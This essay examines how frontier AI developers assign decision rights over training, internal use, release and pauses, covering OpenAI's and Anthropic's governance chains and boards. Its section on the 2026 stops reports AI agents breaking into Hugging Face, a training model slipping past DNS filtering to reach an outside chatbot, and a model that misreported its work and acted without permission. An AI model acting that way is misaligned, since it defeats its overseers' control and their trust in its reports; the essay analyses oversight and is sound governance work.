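# Reorganising AI developers to govern their own work

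## What changing a developer's structure means

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and a model acting on its own could do damage that nobody intended. Governance means deciding what such a company builds, which risks it accepts and who can make it stop, and it comes in three kinds.

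Governments can impose rules from outside. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to managing risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of what they published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

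Companies also publish policies about themselves. The main one is the safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer measures and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. Twelve companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit have published one.

A developer's internal structure is the arrangement of power inside the company. It includes who owns the company, who sits on its board, who reports to whom, who checks the work, and what protects an employee who objects. It also includes decision rights, meaning the recognised authority of a named person or body to make or block a given decision. Changing the structure means changing at least one of these, for example by giving the head of safety the right to block a release or having the auditors report to the directors instead of the chief executive. A longer safety framework does not change the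 structure unless somebody's powers change with it.

The three kinds are connected, because outside rules can require that a structure exist. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's Act by signing a Code of Practice. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), signatories must assign responsibility for assessing their own risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code still leaves the company to make the important choices of who does the assessing and where in the company they sit.

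The board of directors is the highest body in a company. It sets how much risk the company will take, delegates the running of the business, and oversees the people who run it. The chief executive is the most senior of those people. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, notes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may sit on the board and even chair it, which makes them one of their own overseers. A public benefit corporation is a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That gives directors a reason to turn down a profitable but dangerous release, but it doesn't provide anyone to tell them the release is dangerous.

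### One policy sentence, worked through

Suppose a developer has published the policy "we will not release a model without adequate safeguards". Nine days before a release, its safety staff find that a persistent tester can get past the model's filter against requests for help with dangerous pathogens about one time in fifty. The product team replies that an outside biologist thought the leaked answers were no better than a textbook. Everyone involved has read the policy and thinks they are following it.

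The policy uses only "we" for whoever judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If the head of product decides, a person whose success depends on the launch is weighing the case against it. The head of safety may reach the opposite answer from the same facts.

The judge also needs someone to supply evidence. The one-in-fifty figure is worrying and the biologist's opinion is reassuring, but the team that wants to ship could write a one-page summary that mentions only one of them without saying anything false. Whoever runs the tests and writes the summary therefore already has a good deal of influence over the decision.

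If the chief executive can reverse the head of safety's refusal with a phone call, the head of safety has only an advisory role. The reversal has consequences for the person who makes it if the full board or a regulator hears about it, but almost none if it stays private.

The last question is whether a disputed model waits until someone settles the disagreement or is released unless someone stops it. With nine days left before launch and no appeal that can be decided in that time, the model is released on schedule by default.

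A promise about release leaves a further gap, because a company could keep it and still run the model on its own systems for months. Developers use new models inside the company (internal deployment), often before the public sees them. Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft and harmful autonomous action among the dangers that come before public launch, and they observe that outside checks mostly do not cover this period.

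Here is the same promise with the structure written in:

Before anyone inside or outside the company uses a model, the head of safety decides whether its safeguards are adequate, based on tests her own staff ran. Only the board's safety committee may reverse her, and it must do so in writing and send its reasons to the full board within a week. If she finds the safeguards inadequate, the model cannot be used unless the committee reverses her.

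Employees who read a plan that names a head of safety and a review committee would know whom to call, though the plan would be less impressive in a press release than a vaguer one. It could still fail, because the chief executive might dismiss the head of safety or the committee might approve whatever reaches it.

Real frameworks look more like the short version. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and the researchers often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audit. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve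 scored zero on internal audit.

The scores are low partly because the researchers used criteria they call aspirational. The scores also reflect the companies' frameworks at one point in time, and Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, has since rewritten its framework. A company that adopted the best provision its peers had already published for each governance criterion would score 75%. Since those provisions exist, not knowing how to write them cannot explain why most companies leave them out.

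The scores measure what companies put in their documents, not how they behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with good practices but little documentation would score badly. Scores can also be too high, because developers don't always keep their written commitments. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

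### The Three Lines Model

Banks and other large companies already have a standard way of dividing up this kind of work, called the Three Lines Model. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, places them around the turn of the century and says the model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

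In the pathogen filter example, the first line is the researchers and product managers who build the model and its filter. They own the risk, so they test and repair the filter. In Schuett's version for AI companies, responsibility runs from the research lead up to the executive in charge of research or product. The second line is the safety staff, who assess and limit the risks of models that other teams build, along with specialists in areas such as security and compliance. They attack the filter themselves, ask how the biologist chose which answers to read, and tell management what they think. The third line is internal audit. Without rerunning the tests, auditors can check whether they took place as the policy required, whether the one-in-fifty figure reached the person who had to decide, and whether anyone softened it on the way. They report their findings to the board.

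The safety function and the auditors both criticise other people's work, but the safety function belongs to management. According to the IIA, such staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Auditors are independent because they answer to the board and stay out of management decisions. Gomez and colleagues describe what auditors produce as assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

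The IIA allows companies to blend the first two roles, and AI developers have an obvious reason to do so, because the people who know best how to test a model's refusals are often those who trained it to refuse. When one team does both, it evaluates its own work. The IIA published a revised version of the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, and Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure. The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, thinks the new definition of the second line has become so broad that it might include senior managers and production supervisors. He also recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain internal audit's place among other functions, not to be a framework for organisations to adopt.

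A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that the model works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The evidence he did find covered only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics he cites worry that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, since each layer can assume that another has caught the problem. Others point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. The model is still useful for finding jobs that nobody is responsible for, but having someone responsible for every job is not a good reason to relax.

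### Four stages of a reform

Companies announce changes to their structure long before anyone can judge them, so it helps to ask how far each change has progressed. One example is a board safety committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee AI risk.

| Stage | What has happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company has promised a committee | Is there a dated public statement that commits this company? |
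| Created | The committee exists | Who are its members, and when did they first meet? |
| Empowered | A binding text gives it authority | Which charter, bylaw, contract or law lets it demand information or block a decision, and who can repeal that text? |
| Used | It has exercised the authority | On which recorded occasion did it act, and what did management have to do as a result? |

In September 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord belongs in the top row, as does the timetable that followed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet"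 by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A first meeting would show that the committee exists, but not what it has the power to forbid.

People often check only whether a committee has been created, because a list of members is easy to find and looks like proof. But the committee can lack information if its only papers come from the executives it oversees, and it can lack authority if its charter only lets it make recommendations. Even with both, its members may never be willing to oppose the chief executive. Marks asks what board or management decisions the revised Three Lines Model changes, and that is the right question for a committee too.

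The test for "used" is the hardest to apply fairly. A committee that has never blocked a release may have seen no bad proposals, managers may have quietly dropped the bad ones because they expected a refusal, or the committee may have approved everything without scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the lack of blocked releases alone, so smaller signs of use also count, such as a condition attached to an approval, a delay while someone answered a question, or a recorded dissent. The stages can also happen out of order. A persuasive head of safety with no formal power may stop a release, which is valuable, but that influence lasts only while the chief executive who listened stays in the job.

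These stages make it possible to test the broad claim that organisations have largely not begun to restructure themselves to govern their work on AI. The claim has early support. Schuett wrote in 2022 that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories seemed to have adopted the Three Lines Model. Schuett (2024) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at these companies extended beyond particular models and security certificates to how the company as a whole makes decisions. All three assessments predate the Accord and rest largely on what companies had made public.

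Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as having "begun". If a promise is enough, the Accord's six signatories have begun and the claim is false for them. That seems too generous, because a promise gives no one new authority. A fairer test is whether an organisation has created and staffed a body or post whose work covers decisions about AI. The claim would gain support if most organisations turned out to have only an announcement, or only a general audit department that never looks at models. It would lose support if several developers could point to binding charters and to occasions when someone used them against management's wishes. It is also quite possible that developers have many committees with very little authority. The claim would then be false as worded, but the concern behind it would be justified.

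Missing evidence also has to be interpreted carefully, since Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do more than they disclose. A company's silence about a committee's charter is stronger evidence than its silence about one tense meeting, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep meetings private. A charter is a few pages long and need not contain trade secrets, and a company that had given a committee real power over its releases would have good reason to publish it.

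## Deciding who may start, release and stop a model

The six decisions that most affect a model's risk are whether to start a large training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a model), whether to let staff use the model inside the company, whether to give it tools or internet access, whether to release it to the public, when to pause work on it and when to resume. A decision map assigns each decision to particular people. The example below is hypothetical and assumes a company with a head of safety and a head of security who don't run research or products, and a safety committee of the board.

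| Decision | Proposes | Advises | Decides | Can block | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Head of research | Safety and security staff | Chief executive | Head of safety | Expected abilities; dates for tests during the run |
| Use inside the company | Head of research | Safety and security staff | Head of safety | Head of security, until the board committee rules | Model version, users, tools, test results |
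| Tools or internet access | Team that wants the tool | Security staff | Head of safety | Head of security, until the board committee rules | Exact permissions and their expiry date |
| Public release | Head of product | Safety staff and outside testers | Chief executive | Head of safety; board committee | Evidence, conditions, dissents |
| Pause | Anyone who sees a problem | Nobody beforehand | Safety or security responder on duty | Nobody | Times of the alert, the order and the actual stop |
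| Resume | Team whose work stopped | Staff who investigated the cause | Head of safety | Board committee | Cause, repair, and a test of the repair |

Early decisions matter because by the time a finished model comes up for release, the company has paid for the training and its own staff may have relied on the model for months. Refusing is easiest before the training run starts, but nobody knows much about the model then, so approval to start should include dates for testing it during the run.

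Tools get their own row because the same model can do more damage with them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. During training, however, EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet and will do so until safeguards improve enough. The default is therefore no access, but someone will eventually have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to change it.

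One person on duty can order a pause without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some computing, while failing to pause when necessary could do far more harm. Resuming needs a separate decision, because otherwise the team that wants its run back can restart it as soon as it has patched the immediate fault, before anyone has asked what caused it.

### What Commitment 8 requires

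The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Companies that sign it agree in Commitment 8 to define who is responsible for managing that risk at every level of the organisation, to give those people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

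Measure 8.1 divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories can allocate these to suit their structure, but the Commission presumes that a company has complied if it follows a set pattern close to the Three Lines Model, in which research and product executives own the risk and internal audit reports to the board. Beyond that model, the pattern requires a board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee risk management, and at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor the work without also being responsible for research or product development. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

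The resources in Measure 8.2 include computing power as well as staff, money and information, since a safety team needs time on the company's chips to test the model it is supposed to judge. Measure 8.3 gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

This describes well who should look after a risk, but it doesn't settle who decides, because none of the four responsibilities includes the power to refuse a release. A company could follow the whole pattern and still let its head of product, as owner of the risk, make the release decision. Its chief risk officer would have no product duties, but might also have no power to veto the release.

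The record-keeping is also loose. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, on request. They don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when asked. The map above calls for a record made at the time because people who compile an account after an incident already know how it ended.

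### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI's release process begins with two reports on a model, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, says the final decision rests with the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative. The board committee can also halt a release.

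The chief executive therefore weighs the group's advice while also being responsible for the launch's revenue. Appointing a delegate who reports to him doesn't remove that interest. The advisers also belong to the same management.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document's section on allocating responsibility for risk assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and oversight for EU purposes to the directors of the Irish one. It does not give the job titles that a reader of Commitment 8 would expect, and it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for further detail. Elsewhere, the document lists several executives by title as people who may propose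 changes to it. It is a public summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller account.

Under the same document, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the document doesn't specify who approves it. OpenAI does commit to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This practice is worth copying because people then know in advance when they have to reopen a decision.

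OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording appears to make the group's involvement optional, so a model could enter internal use without the group having seen it. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so these roles could change, but on 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the chief executive as the final decider.

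### Anthropic's chain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its safety framework, took effect on 8 July and leaves these decisions to two people. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report covering its models, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback afterwards.

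An exception covers marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risks. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The procedures don't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can avoid the extra approval by concluding that the role was minor.

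The chief executive has the same conflict as Altman, and it may have sharpened in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares. The officer is the counterweight, but the policy has no rule keeping the officer out of research and product work. The EU's pattern requires a monitoring executive to stay out of both. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Its text could mean that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto, or that the chief executive's view prevails, which would make the officer only an adviser.

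Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's share prospectus didn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The scaling policy does, but it is easier to change than a company's charter. The chief executive and the officer, who have that final say, also propose amendments to the policy, and the board can amend it after consulting the Trust.

Timing also weakens the check. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. Between reports, the officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. When Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report reviews how the company made such internal deployment decisions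 and whether they still look reasonable. The public, and possibly the directors, see most of this scrutiny after staff have begun using the model.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but the clarification does not make anyone responsible for doing so.

### The stops of August and September 2026

OpenAI has provided the clearest recent cases of a developer stopping its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited concerns about the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, and about early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever the release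 plans. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new framework. The rule on Critical models thus coincided with a decision to hold back training, which is harder than delaying a launch because competitors keep training. eWeek attributes the decision only to the company, without identifying who within it decided.

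The September pause followed a smaller incident. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes a model in training that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. On 20 September it got through weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, and consulted an outside chatbot without authorisation. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and its failure to do so caused confusion.

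OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It added blocks in two independent layers, either of which should be enough to prevent that particular access, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days. Exame points out that OpenAI itself judged these protections sufficient. The map's last row gives the board committee a say in resuming because a company that has just lost 11 days of training has a strong motive to believe the repair works.

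OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room. IT之家 reports that it cuts off model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This would have helped in September only if somebody had given the instruction. A person was already looking at the alert, and some of the delay came from a mistaken belief about what the system in use then would do automatically. The reviewer also has to know that the decision is theirs, and software can't fix that.

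On 28 September, a few days into the pause, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

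Withholding the model was a sacrifice for OpenAI, which announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. But the sacrifice was limited, because withholding one of several new models is easier than withholding the only new product of the year. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had added two models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said that more would follow soon.

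Neither account names who made the decision. Reporter.gr attributes it to "the company" and Rai to OpenAI. Jain explained the decision to the press, but neither account presents Jain as having made it. They also leave out whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether Altman or a delegate accepted its advice, and whether the board committee was involved. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse. Without knowing which evaluations they were or the scores, outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell.

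It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. Jain told CNBC that safety matters inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A model could presumably fall below that bar and still meet a lower one for internal use.

Judged by the four stages, someone at OpenAI used a power to stop a release, which is better evidence than any charter. But it doesn't show that the published chain works, because the same outcome could have come from a firm recommendation by the advisers or from a chief executive who thought a launch would look bad after a summer of incidents. In the second case, the next model might be released with the same faults.

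### A one-page map for internal deployment

Both published chains are vaguest about internal deployment, so it is the most useful worked example. In the following map, the head of research wants staff to use a new model for ordinary work. Deadlines are in working days from the request.

| By day | Who acts | What they do | If they miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Head of research | Submits a written request: model version, users, tools, and what it does better than the last model | Nobody uses the model |
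| 2 | Head of safety | Accepts the request as complete or returns it with a list of gaps | The request counts as complete |
| 10 | Safety and security staff | Test the model in an isolated environment without live internet; any tester can attach a dissent | Head of safety may allow five more days, once, which moves the later deadlines too |
| 12 | Head of safety | Approves, approves with conditions, or refuses, with written reasons | The model stays isolated, and the chief executive and board committee hear that the deadline passed |
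| 15 | Head of research or head of security | May appeal to the board's safety committee | The decision stands |
| 22 | Board's safety committee | Upholds or changes the decision in writing | The stricter position stands |

When people disagree, the stricter position applies until the committee rules. Any responder on duty can stop the model's use at once, but only the head of safety can allow it to restart. Approval lapses after 90 days, or sooner if developers train the model further, give it a new tool or make it available to more staff.

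Suppose the testers give the model 200 office tasks, and in three it tries to reach an unapproved web address. The head of research thinks it was only looking for software documentation, which may well be true. On day 12 the head of safety approves the model for 40 engineers to use on the company's code, but without outgoing network connections. The head of research appeals on day 14 because the engineers need documentation from the web to fix faults. The engineers keep using the model under the existing conditions during the appeal, so the disagreement over web access doesn't delay the undisputed uses. On day 21 the committee allows connections to a short list of approved sites.

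If the head of safety had missed the day 12 deadline, the model would have stayed isolated and the directors would have found out. This discourages stalling, as does the rule that an unanswered request counts as complete. But testing may still be thin, because a team with eight days may run only the tests that fit in that time. The head of research can also easily bypass the whole map by calling a new model an update. Tying approval to a specific version, and ending it when training resumes, mostly prevents this, though someone still has to notice that training has resumed.

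A map like this gives auditors something definite to check. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things internal audit could examine. They rate such audits as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves, partly because a company's decision rights change much less often than its models.

### One decider or several, and the cost of waiting

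The map gives the decision to one person, but there is a reasonable case for a committee. Several people bring more kinds of expertise than one, and a chief executive will find it harder to pressure or dismiss all of them. However, a committee can create the false security that critics see in layers of checking, and minutes recording a consensus don't show who was persuaded by what. Committees also have to meet, which can delay a decision. In September a single reviewer was looking at the alert within minutes and the run still went on for hours, so adding people to that decision would have been unlikely to help.

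A single decider, the head of safety, is easier to hold to account, but she may refuse too often because she will get the blame for an accident and none of the credit for a successful product. The right of appeal partly corrects for this. The board could also count how many of her refusals it reverses. A high number would suggest that she is too strict or that the committee is too soft, and the directors would have to look at the cases to find out which.

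OpenAI has a group advise and an individual decide, which seems sound, but the weak point is its choice of individual. For internal use, it would be better to keep the group and give the decision to someone without launch targets, subject to appeal to the directors. A public release also involves commercial judgements that a head of safety isn't placed to make, so the chief executive can decide whether to launch, as long as someone else can decide that the safeguards aren't ready.

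Safety checks take time and computing under any arrangement. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. A wait of 12 working days is about 16 calendar days, or 15% of that interval, and an appeal that runs to working day 22 brings the total to about a month. The delay would be shorter if safety staff began testing before training finished. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

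In its scaling policy, Anthropic makes a more serious objection to delay. If one developer pauses while others press ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This objection has some force against a long pause in development by one company acting alone, but very little against a 12-day wait before staff start using a new model, which hardly changes a company's position in the race. Every developer can also make this argument about the others, and the executive who makes it usually benefits from going ahead. Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. That is sensible, provided that someone other than the chief executive and the officer judges when a decision relies on it.

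## Giving the owners and the board a working check

The safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work for the chief executive, so only people above him can overrule him. Those are the board of directors and the people who elect it, who in most companies are the shareholders.

Directors have more power than they usually use. They can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and set his pay. They can demand documents and question employees without their boss in the room. They can also reserve decisions for themselves, such as whether to start a training run above a certain size. And they can delegate work to a committee of a few directors, which can meet more often than the full board and learn more about one subject. The board does all of this by vote, since a single director can't order anyone to do anything. Most directors also have other jobs and learn about the company mainly from papers its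 executives write.

Shareholders have much less say over any one decision. They vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on whether to launch a product.

### What the law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors have. The main case on oversight is *Caremark* (1996), which involved a health-care company accused of paying doctors who referred patients to it. The judge reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in 2006. Directors break the duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Carelessness isn't enough to break it, and the *Caremark* judge thought this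 might be the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

Courts do sometimes let shareholders' suits proceed. In 2019 the same Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, food safety was the central risk of the business, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a board with no regular way of hearing about dangerous models.

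The duty mainly concerns breaches of the law, though, and Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for lawful business risks that turn out badly. Releasing a dangerous model may be lawful. California's SB 53 could narrow that gap, because a developer that departs from its own published approach to risk may now be breaking the law. Directors who ignored reports of this would then be ignoring illegality, though courts may not see it that way. Shareholders also sue after the harm has happened, and any damages go to the company because they sue on its behalf.

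The duty to weigh a public purpose has similar limits. Delaware lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over how directors weighed that purpose (2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). Someone injured by a model can't sue on that ground.

### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on its members. On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

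Nobody had formally overruled the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them held equity and expected to sell some of it soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could have refused to resign and kept control of the company, but almost all of its staff would have left.

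An independent review put the firing down to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when a board refuses a dangerous release. It is better evidence about dismissal as a tool. Firing the chief executive threatened every employee's shares and the leadership they had chosen to work for, and the board gave them little explanation. Reactions like this may leave a board unable to use dismissal, even if it has no other real power. An order to hold one model for three weeks would threaten staff and investors far less, so they would have less reason to fight it.

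### The Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns only 26% of the shares, but it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker traces this power to a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, whose office supervises charities and had set conditions for not opposing the restructuring.

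The memorandum also strengthened the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it can act if it decides that the thresholds management wrote are wrong. On the scale from announced to used, the committee counts as empowered, because its authority rests on a signed agreement with a state official that OpenAI can't rewrite alone.

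Whether it has used that authority is harder to tell. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question either.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. If the two boards disagreed, the Foundation's main remedy would be to dismiss a board made up largely of its own members. Aprill considers the 2025 settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants, but she doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the potential profits.

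OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He can hear what executives tell the commercial directors without sharing responsibility for the company's results. Both men can raise an alarm, but two people aren't enough to win a vote. If most other members of the committee sit on both boards, they can outvote its chair.

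The agreement could also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. But the attorneys general are outside the company and could refuse.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between two groups that elect different directors. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 with five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In the table, "general votes" are votes by the shareholders as a whole.

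| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | General votes, one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, however many other shares exist | No |
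| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |

The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the trust's purpose as helping to ensure that managers balance the company's goals responsibly. One of the trust's five seats is empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

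The founders control the rest. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the public's. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control Anthropic on his own. But the seven together don't need to own much of the company to control it. By Lichtenberg's figures, each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and together that is roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which wouldn't reduce their 50.1%.

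This arrangement can end if too few founders remain in the group. Founders can leave by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the company can remove them for cause. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would hold the most power in the company, because its share has no expiry date.

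### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model and the Responsible Scaling Officer thinks its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves open whether the officer can veto the release. If not, anyone who still objects has to go to the directors.

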